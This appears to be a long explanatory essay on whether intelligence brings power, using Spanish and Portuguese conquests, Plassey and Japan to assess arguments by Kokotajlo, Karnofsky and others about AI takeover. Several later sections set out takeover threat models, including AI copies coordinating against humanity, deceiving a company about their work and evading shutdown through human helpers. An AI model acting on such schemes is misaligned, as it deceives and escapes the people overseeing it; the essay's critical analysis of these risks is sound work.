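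The national data are a much bigger problem. Many studies of national IQ rely on figures that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen began publishing in 2002. Their first collection covered 185 countries but had test results for only 81, and they guessed the rest from neighbouring countries. Some samples were small or plainly unrepresentative, including one from a home for children with developmental disabilities.

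In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the data for sub-Saharan Africa and found that Lynn and Vanhanen had not chosen their samples systematically. A more careful selection raised the average by more than ten points. Scores also depend on how familiar people are with tests and how well they know the language, so the same score may not mean the same thing in two countries, and these datasets are no basis for ranking peoples. The anthropologist Rebecca Sear has argued that they don't provide accurate or comparable measures of ability at all.

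Some economists use international school tests instead. These have much better samples, but they cover fewer countries and partly measure the quality of schools.

Even perfect data on national IQ scores and wealth would not show that high scores make countries rich, because rich countries can afford better schools, food and healthcare, which raise scores. When Norway increased compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway found that each additional year raised young men's IQ scores by about 3.7 points. Good government could also raise incomes and scores without either causing the other.

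Nobody gave IQ tests in Trevithick's day, so we have no scores to check Patel's example of Britain against. Britain had many inventors, but it also had coal, patents, capital and foreign trade. We can't tell from its success whether its people were more intelligent than their rivals or just had more opportunity to use their intelligence.

### How far do these comparisons apply to AI?

Of the three kinds of comparison, the one between species gives the best evidence that a difference in minds can lead to an enormous difference in power. But it is a single case, and the difference in power took a very long time to develop. Studies of small groups suggest that able people can work together well or badly. The national figures add little because both the scores and their effects are very uncertain.

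AI also differs from early humans in ways that could make it less or more powerful. People can often use what an AI invents, whereas gorillas could not use human inventions. Grace expects AI systems to sell most of their work in the ordinary economy, with the proceeds going to their owners, instead of building up a separate stock of technology. If that happens, their discoveries will make people more powerful too.

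Grace also warns against comparing one machine with the whole of humanity. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would presumably not have built the bomb alone. The exception is a problem that depends on the best mind available rather than the total amount of work. If no human can solve a mathematical problem, the first machine to solve it has surpassed all of us at that task, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician.

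However, AI could be powerful even if the cultural explanation is right. An AI can learn from much of what people have written down, so it doesn't have to start where Alice did. Grace thinks AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating with each other, the abilities that made humans powerful according to the cultural explanation. AI systems may still lack knowledge that people pick up only by living and working together. People can also refuse them money, legal rights and positions of authority, whereas gorillas never had the chance to set such conditions for humans.

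## How did small forces conquer large empires?

Unlike gorillas, the Aztecs and Incas could bargain with the Spaniards, set conditions for them or send large armies against them. Yet Spanish expeditions of a few hundred men brought down both empires. As far as anyone knows, the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs or Incas, so these cases can show what besides greater intelligence produces a huge gain in power.

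In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues from three conquests that a small force with a modest advantage can occasionally take over a large part of the world. He offers the conquests as precedents for a takeover by AI. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, is not a historian and worked mainly from Wikipedia.

### Mexico

Hernán Cortés reached the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. His licence allowed him to explore and take captives but not to conquer. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan.

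In September Cortés entered Tlaxcala, whose people fought him and then joined him, so he had a powerful ally before he saw the capital. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Tlaxcala was an independent state that had resisted the empire for decades. Kokotajlo instead describes it as a city that was thinking of rebelling, and dates the alliance to the following year.

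Cortés met the Aztec emperor, Montezuma, on 8 November 1519. By the usual account, he took Montezuma hostage and ruled through him for months. In April 1520 Pánfilo de Narváez landed with orders to arrest Cortés and a force about twice the size of Cortés's own. Cortés left 200 men in the capital, surprised Narváez, beat him and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile the men he had left behind massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Montezuma died, probably killed by the Spaniards. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards and their Tlaxcalan allies fought their way out with heavy losses.

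Cortés rebuilt his army in Tlaxcala and began the final assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521. The city fell in August. According to Kokotajlo, Cortés began the assault with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Carballo says only that the Tlaxcalans supplied "tens of thousands" of warriors. Even by Kokotajlo's lowest estimate of the number of allies, only about one in 80 attackers was Spanish.

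### Peru

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war. Pizarro said he came in peace, then ambushed Atahualpa at the town of Cajamarca, killed his attendants and took him hostage. For months the Spaniards gave orders through their prisoner. Then they killed him, allied with some Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco.

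The Spanish installed another Inca, Manco, as a puppet ruler, but he escaped and led a rebellion. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The conquerors also fought a civil war among themselves, and Spain did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after the ambush.

### The Indian Ocean

Afonso de Albuquerque, an officer of the Portuguese crown, usually commanded about a thousand European soldiers. He wanted to control trade by holding a few strategic ports and did not try to conquer the large states inland.

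Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had completed this plan by 1513. *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (de Jesus, 2021) describes slower and less complete progress. Albuquerque was defeated at Goa before he returned and captured it in 1510. He took Melaka in 1511, failed to take Aden in 1513, and secured Hormuz only in 1515, the year he died.

Contemporary figures for Portuguese battles may also be unreliable. Some chroniclers wrote that about a hundred Portuguese held the port of Cochin against 80,000 men in 1504. De Jesus estimates that there were at most 5,000 attackers, and that the defenders were about 130 Portuguese plus the local ruler's small army.

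### Kokotajlo's explanation

Kokotajlo thinks three such conquerors from the same part of Europe within thirty years need a common explanation, although any one of them might have been a genius or very lucky.

Kokotajlo thinks technology is part of the explanation but not enough on its own. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did.

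He therefore adds strategic and diplomatic cunning as an explanation. The conquerors knew how to win allies, when they could get away with breaking a promise, and how to talk their way out of hopeless situations. He attributes this skill mainly to experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for about a century.

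"Cunning" here mostly means knowing things the other side didn't, which is different from being more intelligent. Kokotajlo rules out talent as the main cause because one small region was unlikely to produce so many gifted commanders at once.

Kokotajlo later tested some of these ideas by recording predictions before he read a long nineteenth-century history of both Spanish conquests. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he gave an 80% chance that the Aztecs knew less about Spanish weapons and tactics than the Spaniards knew about Aztec ones, and concluded that this was right. The Aztecs had excellent reports of Cortés's movements from the start, but they had to learn about cannon, cavalry and night attacks by losing battles. He also gave a 65% chance that the Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning, and marked this "unclear" after reading the book.

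The contrast was sharper in Peru, because Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before he set out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Kokotajlo thinks this is why they let Pizarro past their forts, walked unarmed into his ambush and went on obeying their captive emperor.

Kokotajlo graded his own predictions, and many of them were vague. They still support an advantage in information better than one in cleverness.

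### A chain of victories

In a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo models conquest as largely a matter of persuading people to obey you, which doesn't require more strength than everyone else combined. People tend to obey whoever they expect others to obey. A victory makes the winner look more likely to succeed, which brings allies for the next battle, and defeated rivals can become allies too.

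Suppose a captain starts with 500 men and his army doubles every time he wins a battle. After eight wins, he has 128,000. If he has an 80% chance of winning each battle, his chance of winning all eight is about 17%. If he has a 60% chance, it is about 1.7%. A moderate advantage in each battle can therefore make someone ten times as likely to end up with an empire.

On the same figures, a successful conqueror was not necessarily exceptional. If ten ordinary captains set out for every good one, about half of those who succeed will be ordinary.

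If the model is right, how much a small force can conquer also depends on how many people there are to recruit. A reader of the talk compared this with wealth, arguing that the richest people have stayed at the top of something that could grow to the size of the world economy, though they are not a million times cleverer or harder working than average. Kokotajlo agreed, and gave up his earlier idea that a given advantage lets you beat a force a certain number of times your size.

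### Disease

The most common objection to Kokotajlo's essay is that smallpox and other diseases defeated the Aztecs and Incas. Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, argued that even a group with primitive technology could have taken over if it had been immune to a disease that was killing everyone else.

Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Albuquerque, and that in Mexico it killed people on both sides. Even if it had removed 90% of the Spaniards' opponents, an army 10,000 times the size of theirs would still have been 1,000 times as large. He at first conceded that the conquests might have needed a period of "chaos & disruption", but withdrew this after reading three histories.

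The argument from population numbers is weak. Barnett replied that when a society has lost 90% of its people, its chain of command may have collapsed, so it is not simply a smaller version of what it was.

Kokotajlo has a stronger case on timing. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) reports that smallpox reached central Mexico in April or May 1520 with Narváez's expedition. It therefore can't explain the earlier alliance with Tlaxcala or Cortés's entry into Tenochtitlan. The disease reached the city in September or October, after the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out.

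The number of people the outbreak killed is uncertain. The historian Francis Brooks argued that it was mild, but McCaa compared a much wider range of Spanish and Nahuatl sources and concluded that Brooks was wrong. McCaa thinks the death rate was far higher than in European outbreaks but lower than the 50% some writers have claimed.

Smallpox hurt the Aztecs more than the Spaniards and their allies, even if it killed similar numbers on both sides. Montezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac, who had nearly destroyed the Spanish army, died of it after reigning for eighty days. New Aztec rulers usually made subject towns obey by raiding them, but Cuitlahuac's young successor had no time to do this, and Cortés won the towns over one by one. Smallpox also killed Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan leader who had argued for standing by the Spaniards, but by then he had persuaded the Tlaxcalans to do so.

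Cortés told the king that rulers were dying of smallpox in many places and that people asked him to choose their replacements. He had good reason to exaggerate, since he was justifying his disobedience. If even some of this was true, the deaths gave him a chance to install friendly rulers without a fight.

Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%. That range seems about right, but it is too wide to show whether the disease was decisive.

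In Peru, an epidemic preceded the conquest. PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* dates the death of Atahualpa's father, the emperor Huayna Capac, to spring 1528 and attributes it to smallpox. *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993) treats the spread of smallpox to the Andes before Pizarro as well documented, but McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez question in *Why Blame Smallpox?* (2013) whether smallpox killed him. Whatever the disease was, his death left his sons to fight over the throne. Kokotajlo concludes that Pizarro would have done just as well if the same civil war had broken out without an epidemic. He may be right, but then Pizarro owed his opportunity to the war, and perhaps to the disease that led to it, rather than to anything he did.

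### Weapons and horses

After reading the nineteenth-century history, Kokotajlo ranked horses as the Spaniards' most important technology, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He was unsure where to put ships. A shipbuilder in Cortés's army had small warships built on the lake around Tenochtitlan, and Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards might not have won without them.

Kokotajlo says the Spaniards' arquebuses, which were early handheld guns, took about two minutes to reload. He also points out that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. De Jesus quotes the historian John Guilmartin's view that "the Spanish could probably have overthrown the Incas without gunpowder."

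Cortés's better weapons were not enough by themselves to defeat the Aztecs. He had steel, horses and cannon when they routed him in June 1520. By the time he won in 1521, he had also gained boats, more Spaniards and far more native allies, and an epidemic had struck the Aztecs.

The Spaniards may still have been necessary. The Tlaxcalans had large armies and had kept their independence for decades, but they had never taken Tenochtitlan. Without Tlaxcala, the Spaniards would probably have starved or died in battle. If each side needed the other, we can't divide the victory into a Spanish share and a Tlaxcalan share, just as we can't divide X's success between its mind and its army.

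### What the allies wanted

The historian Matthew Restall argues in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* that Cortés was hardly in charge, according to Cañizares-Esguerra's review of the same name. In Restall's account, the Tlaxcalans chose the route to the Aztec capital. They took the Spaniards on a detour to the city of Cholula because its lords had recently left an alliance with Tlaxcala to join the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans also planned the massacre that followed. The captains of the Spanish factions, not Cortés, made the main decisions. The final siege was largely a war among local powers, in which leading families of Texcoco, another major city, changed sides.

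Restall also denies that Montezuma was ever a prisoner. He thinks the emperor, who kept a famous zoo, brought the Spaniards to his palaces to add them to his collection.

Much of the traditional story comes from Cortés's letters to the king, which he wrote to win a pardon and a reward, so Restall is right to distrust it. But Restall's account of Montezuma's motives is also an inference, since Montezuma left no letters. The evidence for the Tlaxcalans' importance is much stronger than the evidence about the zoo.

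Kokotajlo wonders why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' own quarrels and prevailed. Part of the answer is that the Tlaxcalans did use the Spaniards to destroy their greatest enemy. Carballo explains that states in central Mexico usually demanded tribute from the states they dominated but let them run their own politics and religion. The Spaniards' allies expected a similar arrangement, but Spain wanted to rule directly.

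The Tlaxcalans did fairly well for a while. They kept partial self-government for the rest of the century as a recognised "Indian Republic", and fought alongside Spain from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. Joining Cortés was a reasonable choice given what they knew in 1519, but they could not have known how many more Spaniards would come or how many of their own people would die of disease.

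One of Kokotajlo's readers objected to calling Cortés a conqueror because Spain took so long to gain real control. Kokotajlo answered that a people has lost once it has no realistic chance of throwing the invaders out, even if the worst consequences come a century later. This is close to Pettit's idea of domination. By that standard, the Spaniards did not dominate Tlaxcala in 1521, because they still needed its armies.

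### Did Albuquerque conquer an empire?

Albuquerque matters to Kokotajlo's argument because his opponents had guns and had suffered no epidemic. But the political scientist J. C. Sharman doubts that Europeans had any general military advantage in Asia at the time. In *Myths of military revolution*, he attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution partly to local allies but especially to Europeans' "deference to powerful non-Western polities."

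According to a review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* in the Asian Review of Books, Europeans in Asia mostly held coastal ports until well into the eighteenth century, often only because the local ruler tolerated them. On this view, Albuquerque succeeded partly because he did not try to take land and the taxes it yielded, which the great Asian states cared about most.

De Jesus partly agrees. The Portuguese were strongest at sea, where their ships could carry heavy guns, and they did much worse away from the water. In 1547 the governor João de Castro landed about 1,800 men to face a Gujarati army of 5,000. The Gujaratis retreated, and the Portuguese chased them until Castro realised the enemy was drawing his men away from their boats. He pulled back, and neither side attacked.

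But de Jesus gives Albuquerque more credit than Sharman's argument might suggest. In 1512 the Portuguese ships' guns could not break an enemy-held fort near Goa. Albuquerque beat the defenders on land with trained formations of pikemen and gunners, a method he had adopted from veterans of the wars in Italy. De Jesus also thinks it too simple to say that Asian rulers had no interest in the sea.

Local help mattered here as it did in Mexico. G. V. Scammell's *Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia* (1980) attributes European success largely to the skilful use of local conflicts, and describes Albuquerque recruiting everything from mercenaries to war elephants at Goa. Albuquerque's career supports Kokotajlo's claim that a small force can gain a lot with good ships, planning and allies, but it is not a third example of such a force overthrowing a great empire.

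### Clive at Plassey

Robert Clive's victory in Bengal is a better example of conquest without an epidemic. At Plassey in 1757, Clive, an officer of the British East India Company, led about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against roughly 50,000 troops under the ruler of Bengal. Clive had made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's senior commanders, who wanted the throne. Much of the ruler's army did not fight, and the battle was over within a day.

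The victory brought the Company about £2.5 million and Clive himself £234,000. Mir Jafar became ruler, and in 1765 the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. By the 1790s it had more revenue than any other power in India, and it used the taxes to pay for armies and further wars that could win it more land. This fits Kokotajlo's model of a chain of victories very well.

The Battle of Plassey shows that a divided court can help an invader as much as an epidemic can. Clive had good troops and schemed skillfully, but he did not create the hostility between Bengal's ruler and his own nobles and bankers. Without that hostility, Clive would have faced a much larger army that was willing to fight.

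### Expeditions that failed

The cases so far are mostly successes. Kokotajlo argues that this is not a serious problem, because the Spaniards conquered both of the largest empires in the Americas. Their success rate is much lower if we count expeditions instead of empires. When asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of hunger or other causes.

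In 1528, eight years after losing to Cortés, Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them made it to Mexico. Taking a ruler hostage is much more useful when millions of people are used to obeying that ruler. The Maya had no single emperor to capture, and their last kingdom held out until 1697.

Europeans also failed against stronger or better-prepared opponents. A Chinese fleet defeated the Portuguese in 1522, helped by guns copied from Portuguese ones. Asian Review of Books notes that Portugal and the Habsburgs, who ruled Spain, committed many men and much money to North Africa but gained little, and that the Omanis took the Portuguese fortress at Mombasa in 1698.

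Kokotajlo claims only that small forces *occasionally* conquer large regions. Failed attempts don't refute that, but they do count against treating conquest as the normal result of a modest advantage. Without a full list of attempts, we can't say how often such an advantage is enough.

### Japan in the 1850s

In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived near what is now Tokyo with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan had no modern navy, so the technological gap was large and obvious. The government gave in and signed treaties that favoured foreigners. But Japan kept its independence, and within a few decades it had a modern army and industry.

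Kokotajlo's emphasis on experience would explain this. Japanese officials knew how Britain had defeated China in the Opium War a decade earlier, so they had a much better idea of what they were facing than Atahualpa did. They made concessions to gain time and learned the foreigners' methods.

Japan was also divided. Rebels from powerful domains bought Western weapons and overthrew the shogun's government in 1868, but the country did not come under foreign rule. So a technological gap and internal divisions together do not always lead to conquest.

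However, Perry wanted harbours and trade rather than land, and no Western power seriously tried to conquer Japan. Japan had also long had smallpox. Its case is evidence that a well-informed state can survive a large gap in technology, but we don't know how it would have fared against a conqueror as determined as Pizarro was in Peru.

### How much credit do the leaders deserve?

Cortés and Narváez started from similar positions, since they were in the same country in the same year, though Narváez had twice as many men. Cortés won easily, so he was probably the better commander. But HistoryNet reports that Restall calls Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was incredibly lucky, and his later expeditions to Honduras and California went badly. If he had a rare gift for conquest, it should have helped him there too.

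Cortés's skill probably saved his expedition several times, but the fall of Tenochtitlan seems to have depended more on Tlaxcala, the boats and perhaps smallpox. If he had died in 1520, another captain might well have finished the war with the same allies.

Pizarro probably deserves less credit for intelligence and more for nerve. He got much of his plan from Cortés, and it depended on Atahualpa coming to meet him unarmed. He had 168 men, so if Atahualpa had been more suspicious, Pizarro would almost certainly have died and been remembered, if at all, as reckless.

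Albuquerque's planning is easier to see, because he chose his targets over several years, trained his soldiers in new tactics and recovered from defeats. Intelligence may explain more of his success than of Cortés's or Pizarro's. But he also had reinforcements from home and the best warships in the region, and he won much less territory. Clive's bargain with Mir Jafar probably decided the battle of Plassey, but the East India Company went on to build most of its empire without him.

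These judgments are rough, and a historian who trusted Cortés's letters more than Restall does would give him more of the credit. Individual ability seems to explain which captain became rich and famous better than it explains why the empires fell. By 1519 Spain had colonies in the Caribbean, a steady supply of ambitious men, and ships that carried smallpox. If Cortés had failed, others would have kept coming, though the Aztecs would have been much better prepared for the next attempt.

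## What can conquerors and rulers tell us about advanced AI?

People who think an AI could take over point to Cortés, whose few hundred men helped destroy an empire of millions. Those who doubt that intelligence brings power point to Stalin, whose mind doesn't seem remarkable enough to explain his rise.

Cortés's case is evidence about how large an advantage someone needs to gain power, while Stalin's is evidence about whether intelligence is the kind of advantage that helps. Both could be good evidence, because a small advantage might be enough to gain power even if that advantage is seldom intelligence.

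Kokotajlo and Dwarkesh Patel also agree more than their examples suggest. Kokotajlo thinks takeover mostly requires getting people to obey you, and Patel thinks power comes from the authority and trust that get people to work with you. Patel accepts that an AI could have a ruler's skills and drives, but he doubts that getting better at tasks such as coding brings much power.

### What one case can refute

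Kokotajlo argued against a simple model of takeover. An AI will probably start in a laboratory with very little money. According to the model, it could take over only by becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined, which would require godlike intelligence or technology.

The conquests are good evidence against this model. Cortés never had to be stronger than everyone else in Mexico, because he fought one opponent at a time and recruited as he went. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that something can't happen. Kokotajlo doesn't claim much more than this, and says the history "doesn't prove anything about AI, even if it is suggestive."

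He suggests that an AI might need only better software for flying drones, aiming missile defences, breaking into computers and writing propaganda, and no new physical technology. The war he imagines is between groups of people, not between humans and robots, and the winning side relies on AI advisers that end up as the real rulers.

The weak point in the comparison is that the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they defeated. Kokotajlo credits their advantage to better technology and to cunning, which he thinks came from experience. An AI would have no experience of conquest, but he suggests that "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits". The conquests can't show whether it would. An AI could learn from histories of Cortés, but the people it was trying to fool could read them too.

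The conquests also had limits. A reader of the talk asked why no empire has covered the whole world, if each victory makes the next one easier. One answer was that communication gets harder over long distances and people lose their sense of unity when their enemies are weak and far away. The Mongol empire, for example, soon split in a war of succession. An AI might escape some of these limits, since it can communicate across the world almost instantly and doesn't die of old age.

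### Why three successes say little about the odds

Suppose small forces that attempt a conquest succeed either 2% or 20% of the time. If only three captains ever tried and all three succeeded, that would be very strong evidence for the higher rate. The chance of three successes is 0.2³ = 0.8% at the higher rate and 0.02³ = 0.0008% at the lower one, a ratio of 1,000 to 1.

Now suppose 200 captains tried, and a writer picked three who succeeded. This tells us only that at least three succeeded. At the higher rate we would expect 40 successes, so finding three is practically certain. At the lower rate we would expect four, and the chance of at least three is still about 76.5%. The evidence therefore favours the higher rate by only 1 ÷ 0.765, or about 1.3 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 57%.

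If we knew that exactly three of the 200 had succeeded, the evidence would favour the lower rate by more than 100 trillion to 1. The same three stories can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how many failures there were. (These figures treat the attempts as independent, which isn't quite right, because Pizarro learned from Cortés.)

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, and found Albuquerque after about 20 minutes of searching. The successful prediction is some evidence, but he was searching for another success. Even if only 2% of attempts succeeded, 200 attempts would produce about four successes for him to find.

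The failures are easy to find as well. Besides Narváez's march into Florida, a history textbook from Macmillan lists three Spanish expeditions to what is now the United States:

- Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón founded a small settlement on the coast of Georgia in 1526, but sickness and attacks by local people destroyed it.
- Hernando de Soto went looking for another Peru in 1539 and died in 1542, after which his men returned to Mexico.
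- Francisco Vásquez de Coronado spent two years searching for the legendary Seven Cities of Cíbola, which turned out to be a small Zuñi pueblo.

It isn't obvious how to count these. Coronado found no empire, so we could say that he failed to conquer one or that he never got the chance to try. The discussion after Kokotajlo's talk includes a half-remembered claim that 19 of 21 attempts to conquer India succeeded. If that list leaves out invasions too small to be remembered, the true success rate could be far lower. RealClearHistory's *Historically Speaking, Did the West Really Win?* (2019) describes the Americas as the major exception to a long period in which Europeans conquered very little overseas, and two of Kokotajlo's three cases come from the Americas.

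But a low success rate would not make AI safe. If each attempt had a 2% chance of succeeding and failures did nothing to prevent further attempts, 35 attempts would give about even odds of at least one success. Much would depend on whether people learned from the failures, as the Aztecs would have done if they had defeated Cortés.

### What Stalin's career can't show

Stalin is a counterexample to the claim that the most powerful person is always the most intelligent. But we should expect such counterexamples even if intelligence helps a great deal, because gaining that much power also takes ambition, luck and other advantages. Lists of rulers and successful conquerors leave out everyone who tried and failed, so we can't use them to tell whether the more intelligent contenders did better or how often conquest works.

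Rulers are better evidence of how much an office adds to a person's power. Patel's questioner named Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, each of whom leads a state that existed before he took charge. Trump's authority, as Patel says, comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. An AI seeking similar power would have to obtain such an office, control someone who held one, or find a substitute.

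But all these rulers had human brains, so they can't tell us much about a mind well outside the human range. In the invented model with a correlation of only 0.3, each standard deviation of intelligence added 3 points of power, while all other factors combined had a standard deviation of 9.5 points. If we could extend the scale to an AI ten standard deviations above the human average, its intelligence would add 30 points, more than three times that 9.5. So intelligence could be only weakly correlated with power among people and still give a far more intelligent AI an enormous advantage.

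This calculation assumes that each further step adds as much as the last, and that the scale is still meaningful so far above the human range. People who study AI dispute both assumptions. But an AI would also differ from a human ruler in ways unrelated to being more intelligent.

### How an AI's position differs from a ruler's

Stalin needed thousands of officials to carry out his orders, and he could never be sure of their loyalty. An AI could fill many of those posts with copies of itself. Pizarro had to visit Cortés to learn from him, but developers can pass on what one copy of an AI has learned to all the others. An AI could also think much faster than a person. One of Hanania's readers pointed out that at a million times human speed, one second would feel like eleven days.

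Copying an AI has drawbacks too. A trick that fools one copy will probably fool the others, and copies with different instructions or experiences might develop different goals. Thinking quickly is also less useful to an agent that must wait for others to act, just as a general who can plan a campaign in a second still has to wait weeks for the army to march.

In other ways, an AI would start from a weaker position than almost any human ruler. It can't legally hold office. It has no body, so it couldn't seize an emperor unless it controlled robots or had human helpers. And no one has grown up owing it loyalty, as Atahualpa's subjects had to him, who kept obeying him even when he was Pizarro's prisoner.

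An AI also depends on computers and electricity that usually belong to someone else. Cortés destroyed his ships so that his men couldn't retreat, but they could still eat and fight without the ships. An AI that cut itself off from the company that runs its computers would stop working unless it had already found other computers to run on.

An AI might get around some of these weaknesses by working through people, as Pizarro did when he gave orders through Atahualpa. Another of Hanania's readers mentions Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who became a billionaire without anyone seeing him in person. This is good evidence that someone can get rich this way, but not that they can use the money to gain control of a government.

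### Could many ordinary minds be enough?

Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that large numbers can make up for a lack of brilliance, and he repeated the argument in Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023). If he is right, Stalin's career does not rebut the worry about AI. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

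Karnofsky imagines an AI that is no more intelligent than people but can do almost any job a person could do remotely from a computer. Developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so once its developers had finished, they could use the same computers to run a huge number of copies.

To see how, suppose that training the system takes 10³⁰ basic operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the number of copies that could run for a year is

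10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million

Karnofsky's own estimate, which uses a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is several hundred million copies. That would be more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each one.

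The result depends heavily on how much computation training takes. If training took 10,000 times fewer operations and each copy still needed the same amount of computation to run, the developers could run only about 30,000 copies. This would still be a large workforce, but it wouldn't rival humanity.

Karnofsky assumes the copies would work together to overthrow humanity and asks only whether they could succeed. He thinks they could, and that we should worry about them as we would about a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

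Karnofsky accepts that our ability to switch the computers off would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find a way around it. They might persuade people to rent computers for them, or make a company believe that they were still doing their jobs. His comparison with another planet seems to understate the difficulty. People on another planet would have their own land and power stations, out of our reach, whereas the AIs would first have to get these from us.

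Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will keep each other in check. Karnofsky answers that this won't help if the AIs side with each other against us. That is true, but he assumes that they would. Kokotajlo points out that the Spaniards conquered Peru while fighting each other, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously. But the Spaniards shared a king and a religion, and they were surrounded by people who might kill them all. Systems built by rival companies might have much less in common.

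Karnofsky compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people can go from obeying to fighting very quickly once they think they can win. Although plenty of revolutions fail, it is reasonable to worry that a takeover could begin just as suddenly, without the warning signs that some people expect would let us stop it early.

Numbers alone wouldn't decide whether AIs could overpower people. Clive won at Plassey although he was heavily outnumbered, largely because much of the other side didn't fight. If some of the AIs refused to join a takeover, or reported the plan, the rest could lose despite outnumbering their opponents. Karnofsky makes a good case that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent, but his argument relies heavily on the AIs coordinating.

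### The debate between Pinker and Aaronson

Pinker doubts that "superintelligence" is a useful idea. In June 2022 he debated this with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published the exchange on his blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment." For example, a clever basketball strategy is stupid if you are trying to lose, and may be stupid under different rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will produce "just better and better gadgets" instead of one all-powerful mind.

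Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, but he thought almost anyone would call a simulation of Albert Einstein's brain superintelligent if it ran a thousand times faster than the original. If it knew what Einstein knew about physics in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. We could then add simulations of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and thousands of others, all working together at the same speed. Aaronson argued that they would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth.

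Pinker answered that Einstein was "no Einstein" in many areas. In the early 1950s, for example, Einstein wrote that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had proposed threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs unless it submitted to such a government. If either man had thought faster, he would have given the same bad advice, only sooner.

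These examples support Patel's view that brilliance in one field doesn't guarantee good judgment in politics. But Pinker chose them because they were failures, so they have the same weakness as Kokotajlo's list of successes. If a computer can simulate a physicist, it could presumably simulate a gifted politician too.

One of Pinker's two better objections was that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories to check, a searcher who works a thousand times faster can only handle theories about ten bits longer in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Aaronson replied that this missed the point of his example, because Einstein didn't check every theory in turn, and the simulation would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts as well as its extra speed.

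Pinker's other objection was that scientists have to wait for experiments. The wait limits how much time faster thinking can save, but better judgment about which experiments to run can shorten it. Suppose a project takes four years of thinking and six years of experiments. Thinking a thousand times faster would cut the total from ten years to just over six. A team that also chose its experiments well enough to need only half of them would finish in about three.

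A month later, the blogger Sarah Constantin pointed out that Pinker had defended the statistical validity of g. She asked whether, if g measures something real, it could extend well beyond the highest human level. Aaronson reports in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* that he put her question to Pinker.

Pinker answered that g only measures differences within the narrow human range. He compared g to an overall score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers tend to be good fencers, but this doesn't mean we can imagine a "superathlete" by extending the score. He added that if superintelligence means very high scores on IQ tests, we have had it since the 1970s, when simple programs could beat everyone at remembering strings of digits.

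Pinker is right about g, but superintelligence doesn't have to mean a very high g. Bostrom defines it by performance across domains, and we can compare a machine with people at proving theorems, negotiating or planning without putting the results on a single scale.

Pinker also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which he said anyone can imagine but no one will ever have. Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about a single device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books and doing difficult calculations, yet computers now do all of these. He also argued that human brains are unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible, because the birth canal limited their size, they had to run on very little energy, and they didn't evolve to do advanced mathematics.

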